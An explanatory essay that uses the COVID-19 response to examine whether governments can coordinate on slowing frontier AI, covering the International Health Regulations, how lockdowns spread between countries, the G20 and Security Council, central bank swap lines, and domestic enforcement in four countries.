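# What the COVID-19 response shows about international coordination on AI

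## Why compare a pandemic with AI, and what rules existed when COVID-19 began?

COVID-19 is caused by a coronavirus that was new to medicine when the first reports came out of Wuhan, China, at the end of December 2019. The pandemic that followed caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants work on the most powerful AI systems to stop. Most governments closed schools, restricted travel or told people to stay at home within weeks of one another in early 2020. A binding treaty, the International Health Regulations (IHR), already covered how states should respond to such outbreaks. It is administered by the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency.

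People who want governments to slow or regulate advanced artificial intelligence have drawn opposite lessons from the pandemic. Some take it as proof that governments can halt normal life within weeks when they are frightened enough, and others as proof that governments cannot act together, even against a danger that is killing their own citizens.

Pandemics and AI have been compared since at least 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement ranks the risks by severity. It does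 not address whether governments can deal with any of them jointly, and the two lessons differ on that point.

Those who draw a hopeful lesson from COVID-19 compare AI today with the pandemic in early 2020. Governments then had too few tests to know who carried the virus, so the safe course was to keep nearly everyone apart. With testing and contact tracing (finding and warning the people a patient had met), they could isolate far fewer people at much lower cost. On this view, AI is still at the earlier stage, and developers should stop until somebody knows which systems will be dangerous and which safety methods will work. If critics object that a halt would be ruinously expensive, supporters reply that societies paid a heavy economic price to prevent COVID-19 deaths, and that opinion moved very quickly from doubt to action once the evidence was plain.

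Nate Soares of MIRI drew the pessimistic lesson in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). His test case was gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. He argued that a worldwide ban on this research should be easier to achieve than controls on AI. Public money often pays for the laboratories and only a few researchers are keen on the work, whereas huge commercial interests push AI forward and the case for expecting catastrophe from it is more abstract. Yet no such ban was close, even after a pandemic that had cost trillions of dollars and, by his count, killed tens of millions of people. The 2026 MIRI essay adds that societies have done surprisingly little even to protect themselves against the next pandemic through measures such as stockpiling protective equipment or monitoring wastewater.

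Readers of Soares's essay objected that he relied heavily on one case. Some pointed to the slow spread of nuclear weapons, which they thought was harder to achieve than a ban on gain-of-function research. In a reply to *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader complained that Soares seemed to have assumed governments were rational and then despaired when he found they were not. The reader argued that COVID-19 did not prove the situation was hopeless, because governments had acted strongly against other threats.

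Both camps may have their facts right, because they are talking about different abilities. One government can close its own schools, but a worldwide ban on a kind of research takes many governments, each of which has to believe the others are keeping to it.

### Frontier AI, compute and the wish for international rules

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running an enormous number of calculations over large bodies of data. "Compute" means the specialised chips and processing needed to train and run a model, and people often measure it in arithmetic operations. It interests people who want to regulate AI because its supply depends on so few firms. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, in which the campaign group PauseAI argues for halting frontier development, names three: ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines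 that print the finest circuits; TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips; and Nvidia, which designs the leading AI processors.

People want rules on AI for different reasons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists rapid automation that destabilises economies, AI capabilities that weaken nuclear deterrence and so tempt states to strike first, malicious people using cyberattacks and new biological weapons, and surveillance that lets a few people hold extreme power. MIRI worries most that humans would lose control of systems more intelligent than all of them and die as a result.

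The usual argument for making the rules international is that a country which restrains its own developers does nothing to restrain anyone else's. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China, so if it slowed down alone, it would lose its lead before the risk was that small. Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who regards a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. By September 2026, the general press was covering the disagreement. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over calls for a coordinated slowdown, and an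 expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought one might be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

### The International Health Regulations in January 2020

States had already negotiated rules for disease when COVID-19 began. They adopted the International Health Regulations (IHR) in their modern form in May 2005, and the treaty bound every WHO member that did not expressly opt out, as Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* explains. States have amended it since, but the text in force at the time was WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005). Article 2 set two competing aims: to control the international spread of disease and to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade. Every state had to develop the capacity to detect outbreaks and keep an office, the National IHR Focal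 Point, that the WHO could reach at any hour.

**Notification (Article 6).** A state had to assess health events on its territory using a standard decision procedure annexed to the treaty. If it judged that an event might be a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), it had to notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. Urgent events had to be assessed within 48 hours, so under these rules about three days could pass between a report reaching the national authorities and the state notifying the WHO. The state then had to keep supplying details such as laboratory results and case and death counts. Article 7 extended the same duties to any unexpected or unusual event that might become a PHEIC, whatever its origin.

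**Requests for verification (Article 10).** The WHO could act on reports from sources other than the government concerned, but it first had to consult that government and try to obtain confirmation. The government then had 24 hours to reply and share what public health information it had. The WHO also had to offer to help assess the danger. If the government declined this help, the WHO could share what it knew with other governments if the risk was large enough to justify it, while taking the declining government's views into account.

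Two further rules dealt with confidentiality. The WHO could conceal the identity of an unofficial source only if it had good reason to. It also generally had to keep a state's own notification from wide circulation among other governments until a condition was met, such as the declaration of a PHEIC or confirmed international spread. This gave a state that reported early some protection against immediate travel bans, but it delayed the warning to everyone else.

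Under Article 12, the WHO's Director-General alone decided whether to declare an emergency. The Director-General had to consider information from the state where the outbreak was happening, the scientific evidence, the risks to health and to international traffic, and the advice of an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The Director-General also had to consult that state, but it had no veto. If the two could not agree within 48 hours, the matter still went through the Emergency Committee procedure.

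A May 2020 fact sheet on the IHR by VERTIC, a London charity that specialises in treaty verification, sets out how these steps unfolded for COVID-19. The WHO received the first report, of a pneumonia of unknown cause in Wuhan, on 31 December 2019. Thailand reported a case on 13 January, Japan on the 16th and South Korea on the 20th. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was a PHEIC, partly because the treaty offered no intermediate level between an ordinary outbreak and a PHEIC. By the time the committee met again on 30 January, 18 states had reported cases. Its members agreed, and the Director-General declared a PHEIC the same day. The better-remembered announcement of 11 March, that COVID-19 was a pandemic, had no legal consequences under the IHR, which did not contain the word "pandemic" at the time.

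**Temporary recommendations (Article 15).** A PHEIC obliged the Director-General to issue advice to states. This could range from no special measures, through medical examinations and quarantine, to refusing entry to people from affected areas. The Director-General had to consider measures that restricted traffic and trade no more than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. The advice was non-binding under Article 1 and lapsed after three months unless renewed. On 30 January 2020 it included active surveillance, isolation of cases and contact tracing. The WHO recommended no restrictions on travel or trade, saying that they are ineffective in most situations and can divert resources from other work.

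**Additional health measures (Article 43).** A state could go further than the WHO advised, subject to conditions. Its measure had to achieve at least as much protection as the WHO's advice would, and could not restrict traffic more than a reasonable alternative with the same effect. If the measure interfered significantly with international traffic, which meant refusing or delaying people or goods for more than 24 hours, the state had to send the WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours of putting the measure into effect. The WHO could then ask it to reconsider. Another state that suffered from the measure could request talks. So a government could close its border to a country on Monday and explain itself on Wednesday, and the closure stayed in place while the WHO read the explanation. (How many governments explained themselves at all is a question for the record of compliance.)

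Under these articles, the WHO could not send inspectors into a country without that country's consent. The treaty provides for offers to collaborate and on-site help for the national authorities. The WHO also could not fine a state that notified late or ignored a request, or compel a government to adopt a recommended measure or lift a forbidden one. Article 3 affirmed each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws, though it added that those laws should uphold the treaty's purpose. The WHO's only real means of putting pressure on an unwilling government was information, because it could declare an emergency over that government's objection and tell others what it had learnt.

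### Four words for what states do

Article 1 of the IHR defines "verification" as a state's own confirmation to the WHO of what is happening on its territory, so the information comes from the state under suspicion. In arms control, and in most writing on AI agreements, verification means checking by someone other than the party concerned. Airline staff verify in this stricter sense when they ask a passenger for a laboratory's test result instead of taking the passenger's word.

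Enforcement means penalizing those who break a rule, as a police officer does by fining someone for breaking a stay-at-home order. Enforcement and the ability to detect violations can each exist without the other. A government may threaten heavy fines but have no way to find out who went out, or an inspector may establish a breach that nobody has the power to punish. During the pandemic, governments routinely checked whether individuals were following the rules and punished those who weren't, but the IHR gave the WHO no power to do either to states.

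The other two words concern how states come to act alike. Welsh's *International Cooperation Failures in the Face of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a report for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, places dealings between states along a spectrum. At one end governments compete, as when they bid against each other for masks and tests. Next comes policy diffusion, in which officials study other countries' experience and borrow from it. In coordination, states agree to take particular actions together, usually under a common rule or standard. Welsh's example is the later joint targets for vaccine distribution. She reserves "cooperation" for deeper arrangements, with reciprocal commitments and harmonised policies. Her last two categories differ in degree, and "coordination" can be used for both, to mean that states adjust their actions to one another by agreement, as when two neighbours settle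 on a common date for reopening their border.

Convergence means that states end up with similar policies without any agreement. Much of what Welsh calls diffusion is convergence. Western officials followed South Korea's handling of the virus through public sources, often with little contact with the Koreans who had designed it. A government that then set up similar testing had converged with South Korea without making it any promises. Competition can also lead to convergence, as when several governments ban the export of medical supplies and harm one another.

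Some writers on AI would count part of this as coordination. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people picture coordination too narrowly, as a central agreement that every party is tempted to break. She observes that many countries have barely pursued the genetic manipulation of humans, without, to her knowledge, any explicit coordination. She suggests that similar national rules on AI could develop in the same way if governments came to fear the same thing. That is a fair point about how restraint can start, but convergence should be distinguished from coordination because a government that has merely converged with its neighbours can change course as soon as its own reasons change, without breaking a promise.

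## Did governments coordinate in early 2020, or copy one another?

At the beginning of March 2020, few governments had serious restrictions in force against COVID-19. By the end of the month, most did. Knowing what each government was reacting to helps show whether they coordinated or merely converged. The fullest chronology comes from the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which published its report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic*, in May 2021. The WHO's member states had requested the inquiry a year earlier, and Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired it.

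### From Wuhan to the closures of March

- 30 December 2019: Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning. By that evening the WHO had learnt of the outbreak by three routes: a query from Taiwan's disease control agency, a service that scans public sources for signs of epidemics, and its own office in China, which had seen a bulletin from Wuhan.
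- 3 January 2020: The WHO asked China for verification under Article 10 of the IHR and received initial information on 44 cases. Two days later it alerted all governments.
- 11 January: The complete genetic sequence of the virus became public.
- 20 January: Chinese health experts confirmed on national television that the virus was passing from person to person.
- 23 January: China locked down Wuhan. It had reported 830 cases and 25 deaths.
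- 30 January: The WHO's Director-General declared the PHEIC, with 98 known cases outside China.
- 4 February: The Director-General told member states of 20,471 confirmed cases in China and 176 in 24 other countries.
- 4 March: Italy's government closed every school in the country, at first until 15 March, as Grassi and Marino (2021) record.
- 11 March: The Director-General called the outbreak a pandemic. By then 114 countries had reported 118,000 cases between them.
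- 23 March: The United Kingdom went into lockdown.

Between early February and early March, most governments did very little. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". When the Emergency Committee recommended the PHEIC, it had said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they took strong measures. Only a minority of countries then took comprehensive measures. Many waited until March, when they had widespread cases of their own, saw transmission growing elsewhere or had hospitals filling up.

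The Panel gave two reasons for the delay. Most governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and while nobody could be sure how bad the disease would be, they expected to lose less by waiting than by acting. Poverty and weak administration explain little of the delay. *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19*, a chapter of Welsh's report for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes many of the countries that the virus reached first as "high-capability states" and finds that only some of them responded well early on. Experience seems to have mattered more. The Panel found that the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a related and deadlier virus, had led East and South-East Asian governments to set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak.

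The Panel also thought that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, and that the WHO could have told countries to assume human-to-human transmission before anyone had proved it. But an earlier declaration would have given governments at most eight more days. Most of them let more than four weeks pass after the actual one without acting, even though it was the formal warning that the treaty promised them.

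In the *Module 2 Report* of the UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry, published in November 2025, the chair also describes February 2020 as a lost month, a judgement the inquiry reached independently of the Panel. All four UK governments had relied in part on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, but held that the governments had made it necessary by acting too slowly. Both inquiries had the benefit of hindsight, as the Panel acknowledged about itself.

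### How the closures spread

Governments tightened restrictions abruptly in March 2020. *A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021) measures the change using the stringency index from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database of daily policies in about 190 countries. The index scores each country's closures and movement restrictions from 0 to 100. At the start of March, 90% of countries scored between 0 and 25, and at the end of the month, 90% scored between 45 and 95. Countries also introduced measures in a similar order, usually starting with information campaigns and travel controls and leaving stay-at-home orders until late.

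Local conditions cannot account for this, because most of these countries had recorded no COVID-19 deaths. By June, 72 of them had still not had an outbreak of more than 50 cases a day. The government of a country with no deaths might close schools because it has seen what happened in Lombardy's hospitals and wants to act in time, or because its neighbours have closed theirs and it does not want voters to ask why it hasn't.

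*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) tried to measure how far governments followed one another in adopting nonpharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), which are measures against infection other than drugs or vaccines. The study covered 36 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, from 15 January to 30 March 2020. It tracked five nationwide measures: school closures, workplace closures, bans on public events, limits on movement within the country and public information campaigns. Four of the five spread to about 80% of the countries within two weeks in March.

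Their method was a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here the event was a government's adoption of a measure, and each country's clock started with its first confirmed case. In simplified form the model is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βX)

The left-hand side is the rate at which countries that have not yet adopted a measure do so on day t. It equals a baseline rate, h₀(t), which the country's characteristics X scale up or down. The quantity exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.10 means that one more unit of a characteristic raises the rate of adoption by 10%, and a ratio below 1 means that it slows adoption. From 138 adoptions Sebhatu and colleagues estimated these ratios:

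| One unit more of | Hazard ratio | Effect on the rate of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in the same region that have already adopted the measure | 1.32 | 32% faster |
| Population density (logarithm, so about 2.7 times as dense) | 2.01 | Twice as fast |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 0.70 | 30% slower |
| Points on a 100-point index of income inequality | 0.81 | 19% slower |
| Points on a 100-point index of electoral democracy | 0.94 | 6% slower |
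| COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people | 0.10 | Too imprecise to tell |

The ratios multiply, so a government with three earlier adopters in its region would act at about 2.3 times the rate of one with none. A country's own deaths predicted its timing poorly, and using confirmed cases instead did not change the main results. Spare hospital capacity apparently let some governments wait. More democratic countries acted more slowly, mainly in closing schools and workplaces, but responded more strongly to their neighbours. By the model's coefficients, each additional adopter in the region raised the rate of adoption by a little over a fifth for a country scoring 74 on the democracy index, and by a little over a half for one scoring 92.

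The model's pseudo-R-squared, a rough measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.10 to 0.16 when the researchers added neighbours' choices and the level of democracy. Most of the variation in timing therefore remains unexplained. These results also don't show what percentage of adoptions neighbours caused.

Governments facing the same danger may also act at the same time without looking at one another, and no statistical model of this period can fully separate that from imitation. Sebhatu and colleagues acknowledged this, so they counted earlier adopters in the same region rather than across the whole OECD. The wider count gave similar but weaker results. But neighbours also share travellers, and therefore outbreaks. The number of earlier adopters could only rise during March, and public alarm was rising too. Many politicians were also reading the same research, notably a simulation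 study from Imperial College London, released on 16 March, which recommended distancing for the whole population. Sebhatu and colleagues did check whether the WHO's announcement of 11 March could explain their findings, and it could not. Their results are good evidence that neighbours' decisions predicted a government's timing better than the country's own death toll did, but weaker evidence that imitation was the main cause.

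### Why reopening did not spread in the same way

Sebhatu and colleagues expected governments to follow one another in lifting restrictions as well, but a later study with two more years of data contradicts them. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) examined daily stringency scores and epidemic trends in OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. It used spatial econometrics, a family of methods for estimating how far a place's outcomes depend on those of places nearby. A country tended to tighten its rules within days of its neighbours tightening theirs, but there was no discernible effect when neighbours relaxed their rules.

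In *Policy emulation and government intervention*, an article for the free-market think tank ECAEF, Curini estimated the overall influence of neighbouring countries. After allowing for domestic infections and deaths, a typical change (one standard deviation) in neighbours' average stringency had about twice the effect on a government's own stringency as a typical change in deaths per million at home. Governments also tended to copy the nearest countries rather than those that had contained the virus best, which suggests that they were not mainly learning from success.

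Curini offers three explanations for the asymmetry. Emergency rules gave some people a stake in keeping them, including members of special pandemic committees and experts whom the crisis had made famous. Governments and voters overestimated the danger of reopening and underestimated the cost of staying closed. And leaders who had spent months defending a restriction feared looking incompetent if they dropped it. Italy's government first announced that schools would close for eleven days, but they stayed closed until the end of the school year. The following winter, Switzerland opened its ski resorts while Italy kept its own shut, a difference Curini attributes to Swiss confidence that the country could cope with a surge. In the data too, the asymmetry was stronger where institutions were weaker.

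Curini also argues that governments probably kept restrictions too strict for too long, but that depends on how much the measures reduced infection. The journal article says only that some repeals might have come too late.

Government policies also diverged worldwide as countries reopened. Phillips and colleagues found that stringency index scores for the middle half of countries spanned 17 points in early April 2020 and 30 points by mid-June. Europe was a partial exception, as the share of its countries with stay-at-home orders fell from more than 60% in April to 5% by mid-June. The European Commission launched a joint reopening initiative that month, but summer was coming and cases had fallen, so it is hard to say what the initiative contributed.

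A restriction that spreads by imitation comes without an agreed way to end it. A government that closed its schools partly because its neighbours had done so felt no similar pressure to reopen when they did, and had to make that decision and take any blame alone. Negotiated rules can include an end point, such as the expiry date that the IHR set for the WHO's temporary recommendations. People who want AI developers to stop until somebody knows which systems are dangerous need governments to agree on what would count as knowing. If governments imposed a halt by copying one another, some might let developers resume within months, and others might keep their bans long after the reasons for them had gone.

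### The G20 and the Security Council

Governments had forums where they could have reached an agreement. One was the G20, a group of the largest economies, which had helped steady the world economy after the 2008 financial crisis. Its leaders held an emergency video summit on 26 March 2020, when more than three billion people were already under lockdown and over 21,000 had died. The News International reported criticism that the group had been slow.

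The G20 leaders promised "a united front against this common threat" in their statement. News coverage, including Bloomberg News' *G20 leaders commit to 'whatever it takes' to overcome virus* (2020), highlighted the more than $5 trillion that the leaders said they were injecting into the world economy. This was the total of what members were spending, lending and guaranteeing at home, not a common fund, and announcing it created no obligations between them. *Selected Steps against a Comprehensive Threat* (Kirton and Warren, 2020), an assessment from a research group that follows the G20, welcomed the statement as "long-awaited". By April, 75 countries had controls on exports of medical supplies and medicines, according to the Independent Panel.

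The UN Security Council took much longer. It is the one UN body that can bind all member states and impose sanctions. On 23 March the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a worldwide ceasefire so that aid could reach people in war zones. France and Tunisia sponsored a draft resolution supporting his call. Disagreement between the United States and China held it up for more than three months, according to Negri's *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolution 2532*. The United States objected to any mention of the WHO, even an indirect one, and China opposed American wording about states' duty to be transparent and accountable in managing the pandemic.

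The Council adopted Resolution 2532 by 15 votes to none on 1 July 2020, five months after the PHEIC declaration (UN Security Council, 2020). Members reached agreement by removing what they disagreed about. The text does not name the WHO, though it cites a General Assembly resolution that does. It calls for a ceasefire but includes no penalty for those who keep fighting, and it sets no common policy on borders, testing or closures. "We have really seen the body at its worst," Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflict, told SABC News.

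The Council had done better six years earlier, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In September 2014, about six weeks after the WHO declared a PHEIC, it unanimously passed a resolution that 130 states had sponsored. Negri notes that this one recognised the WHO's leading role and urged countries to follow its temporary recommendations. The Council had the same legal powers in 2020, but by then two permanent members, the United States and China, were arguing about who was to blame for the pandemic, whereas Ebola had not caused such a conflict. Any agreement on frontier AI would need these two countries most.

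### The dollar swap lines

Central banks did much better in the same month, using an arrangement they had built before the crisis. Banks and companies worldwide borrow in US dollars, and in March 2020 frightened lenders stopped supplying them. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, can create dollars, but it does not normally lend to banks in Frankfurt or Tokyo. Instead, it provides dollars to their central banks through swap lines. In a swap, the Federal Reserve exchanges dollars for the foreign central bank's currency, and both sides agree to reverse the trade on a fixed date at the same exchange rate, with interest. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its own country and bears the loss if they fail to repay.

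The Federal Reserve had opened temporary dollar swap lines during the financial crisis that began in 2007. In 2013 it made them permanent with the European Central Bank and the central banks of Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Switzerland. So on Sunday 15 March 2020, the six central banks only had to change the terms. They jointly announced a lower interest rate and added 84-day loans to the existing one-week loans. Four days later the Federal Reserve opened temporary lines to nine more central banks, including those of Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, for up to $60 billion each. On 20 March the original six agreed to offer one-week dollar loans daily instead of weekly. Use of the lines peaked at roughly $450 billion in late May. The extra cost of obtaining dollars abroad fell sharply within weeks, although the Federal Reserve's huge purchases of American government bonds also helped.

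This was full coordination, and it took the central banks only days. Several things made it easier than agreeing on a common policy on closures would have been. There were few parties, and they had used the same contracts before. Nobody needed inspectors, because the Federal Reserve held the other side's currency until it got its dollars back. The United States also had a strong interest in lending, since foreign banks short of dollars might have sold American assets in a panic. Finally, the Federal Reserve could choose its partners, and it did not include China or India.

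Governments had nothing comparable for school closures or stay-at-home orders. Almost none had promised another government to impose such measures, or to keep them for any length of time. The wave of closures therefore shows that most governments can accept enormous losses within a month when each is frightened, and people who hope for rapid action on AI can fairly cite it. But it doesn't show that states can bind themselves. Evidence of that would be governments keeping restrictions they no longer wanted because they had promised other governments they would.

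## What did governments enforce at home, and did it work?

During the pandemic, police officers, local officials and national courts imposed penalties under national law. No international body fined or detained anyone for leaving home. Governments varied widely in how much they relied on compulsion, and England, China, New Zealand and Sweden cover most of the range.

### England: fines as a last resort

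On 26 March 2020 ministers used a 1984 public health law to ban people in England from leaving home without a "reasonable excuse". Police could arrest people in extreme cases or issue a fixed penalty notice, a fine that lets the recipient avoid prosecution and a criminal record. *Policing the Pandemic in England and Wales* (McVie, Murray and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fine for a first offence was initially £60 and doubled with each repeat up to £960, and that by September 2020 the first fine was £200 and the maximum £6,400. Organisers of large gatherings risked a £10,000 fine, and police had issued 284 of these by mid-March 2021, according to Police Professional's *Nearly 100,000 fines handed out for Covid regulation breaches since last March* (2021).

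Under national guidance, officers were supposed to engage with people, explain the rules and encourage them to comply before enforcing the rules. By the end of May 2021, police in England had issued 110,502 fines for breaking the rules on movement and gatherings or for ignoring instructions, about one for every 500 residents. Police forces and the records office later cancelled 5.5% of the fines. People from ethnic minorities received fines at 2.3 times the rate of white people. McVie and colleagues caution that this does not prove discrimination, because nobody knows how often each group broke the rules.

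Fines are a poor guide to compliance. Police in England processed only 184 fines under the self-isolation rules in 17 months, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Update on Coronavirus FPNs issued by forces in England and Wales* (2022). Yet Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021) found in repeated UK surveys that only about 43% of people who had had symptoms said they had fully isolated. Self-isolation is harder to police than a ban on parties, which officers can see from the street, because they have to visit people to find out whether they have stayed at home.

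The rules also changed so often that officers could not always tell which ones applied. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes people confusing official advice with binding law, which in some cases made enforcement "practically impossible or legally uncertain". Most restrictions in England ended on 19 July 2021, and the legal duty to self-isolate ended in February 2022.

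### China: sealed buildings and short detentions

Wuhan's lockdown began on 23 January 2020 with an order that stopped public transport and outbound trains and flights. In February the city's epidemic command centre closed off every residential block and left each with a single entrance, which staff guarded day and night. Lex-Atlas' *China's legal response to Covid-19* estimates that this confined about 11 million people to their apartments. The WHO's representative in China called the measures "new to science".

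According to China Daily's *Details of implementing 20 measures explained*, China's infectious disease law let governments at county level and above order lockdowns. Police usually punished individuals under Article 50 of a public security law, which allowed a warning, a fine of up to 500 yuan (about $70) or five to ten days' detention. None of these penalties required a prosecutor or a trial. Sixth Tone reported that residents were detained for hiding their travel history, slipping out of locked-down areas and, later, refusing tests.

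The legal basis was doubtful. Article 50 applies to orders issued in a "state of emergency". Under the constitution, only two national bodies can declare one, and neither did. NPC Observer's *"State of Emergency" and Enforcement of China's "Zero-Covid" Policy* (2022) finds strong evidence that the drafters intended the constitutional meaning. But courts had accepted a looser reading for years, including in a case about a woman who burned mulberry branches during a fire ban.

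Criminal charges for spreading disease were rare in China because prosecutors had to show that the accused had spread the virus or created a serious risk of doing so. By mid-April 2020, they had charged 2,416 people with epidemic-related crimes, according to China Services Info's *Over 2,400 prosecuted for epidemic-related crimes in China*. Only 26 were charged with hindering disease control. Many of the others were accused of fraud, selling fake goods or obstructing officials. These totals leave out Article 50 cases, which police handled alone.

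China's zero-COVID system kept infections very low until the far more contagious Omicron variant arrived. Shanghai, previously known for targeted controls, went into a citywide lockdown in spring 2022. On 11 November the central government banned local officials from imposing arbitrary lockdowns. Protests broke out in several cities later that month, and on 7 December the government abruptly abandoned the policy.

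### New Zealand: a guarded border

New Zealand's government tried to eliminate the virus, not just slow it. In March 2020 it closed the border to almost everyone except citizens and residents and told everyone in the country to stay at home. It issued the first orders under the Health Act of 1956. The High Court later held that the instruction to stay at home was justified but unlawful for its first nine days, because no valid order yet required it.

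In May 2020, New Zealand's Parliament passed the *COVID-19 Public Health Response Act 2020*, which created a dedicated legal power for the response. Police constables, senior health officials and other people authorised under the Act could enforce it. A deliberate breach could bring six months in prison or a fine of NZ$4,000, and lesser breaches a fee of NZ$300. Parliament sharply increased both the fine and the fee in late 2021.

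New Zealand police mostly issued warnings. During the strictest phase of the first lockdown, they recorded 5,857 breaches, warned 5,041 people and prosecuted 629, according to Newshub's *Coronavirus worst districts for lockdown breaches revealed by police* (2020). RNZ's *More than 400 people convicted for breaching Covid-19 restrictions* (2021) reported that judges sent 85 of the 460 people convicted in 2020 to prison.

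After that, much of the enforcement took place at the border. Nearly everyone who arrived had to spend 14 days in one of about thirty guarded hotels, which were much easier to monitor than two million homes. More than 100,000 people passed through the hotels in the first year, and RNZ's *MIQ escapee numbers near zero after police get tougher* counts 62 who broke the rules. Only three did so in the four months from mid-December 2020, after police had become more willing to prosecute.

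The more contagious Delta variant got past the border in August 2021, and the government gave up on elimination that October. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026) judges that the elimination strategy saved many lives but that the government was too slow to adapt to later variants. The commission also found that Auckland's lockdown at the end of 2021 lasted longer than necessary (RNZ, *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated*, 2026). The last requirements under the Act ended in August 2023 (New Zealand Police, 2026).

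### Sweden: advice, with a few bans

Sweden never ordered its population to stay at home. Its communicable diseases law relies heavily on each person's duty to avoid infecting others, and it gave the government no clear power to confine healthy people nationwide. The Public Health Agency asked people to work from home, avoid unnecessary travel and keep their distance. Schools for children under 16 stayed open.

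Sweden had a few binding rules. From 29 March 2020 the government banned public gatherings of more than 50 people, and organisers who ignored the ban risked a fine or up to six months in prison. It also banned visits to care homes, and local inspectors could close overcrowded restaurants. But there was no penalty for going out, so Sweden has no figure comparable to England's 110,502 fines. The city of Lund spread chicken manure on the grass in its main park to keep students away on a festival night in April 2020.

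In January 2021 a temporary law let Sweden's government limit the number of people in shops, gyms and other businesses. The government lifted most restrictions in February 2022. That month an official commission concluded that Sweden had been right to avoid a general lockdown but should have taken stronger measures much earlier, in February and March 2020.

### Measuring rules and measuring behaviour

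The Oxford stringency index, introduced above as a score from 0 to 100, is the usual way to compare government restrictions. Hale, Angrist and colleagues (2021) describe how it works. Researchers grade nine policies for each country and day: closures of schools, workplaces and public transport; cancelled public events; limits on gatherings, on movement within the country and on international travel; stay-at-home rules; and public information campaigns. Each policy gets a score:

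score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the level of the policy and N is the highest possible level. F is 1 for policies that can be local or national. For these, f is 1 if the policy is national and 0 if it is local, so a local policy loses half a level. An absent policy scores 0. If a government closes all schools (level 3 of 3) in only one region, the score is 100 × 2.5/3, or about 83. The index is the simple average of the nine scores.

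Two countries can therefore reach the same total with very different rules. Advice counts too, since a national recommendation to stay at home scores 33. The index doesn't measure how strictly police enforced a rule or whether people obeyed it.

Phone data measure behaviour more directly. Google published daily counts of visits to shops, workplaces, stations and parks, compared with the median for the same weekday in January and early February 2020. The counts came from users who had turned on their location history. These data can show that people stopped going to restaurants, but not whether those who still went kept their distance.

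Much of the fall in movement came before legal orders or without them. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone records to track visits to more than two million American businesses. They compared neighbouring places within the same commuting area where only one local government had ordered people to stay at home. Visits fell by 60% overall, and the orders explained only 7 percentage points of that. Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) similarly found from bank records that spending fell by about 29% in Denmark, which closed much of its economy, and by about 25% in Sweden, which did not.

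These are rich countries, where many people could work from home or live on savings for a while. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2020 examined a much wider group of countries and found that lockdowns and voluntary distancing contributed about equally to the fall in economic activity. Voluntary distancing mattered less in poor countries, probably because fewer people could afford to stay home.

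Surveys can cover behaviour that phone data do not show, such as meeting friends indoors, but respondents may not want to admit to breaking a rule. A list experiment lets them answer without admitting it directly. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show one group a list of harmless statements and the other the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I met friends". Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.28, the difference implies that about 28% of people met friends.

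Munzert and Selb (2020) tried this in Germany early in the pandemic and got that 28% figure. A direct question produced 22%, but a second direct question, worded to make meeting friends sound more acceptable, produced 47%. Similar experiments in Denmark by Larsen, Nyrup and Petersen (2020) found no sign that people were hiding breaches. So respondents may not have lied much, but survey estimates of compliance depend heavily on how the question is worded.

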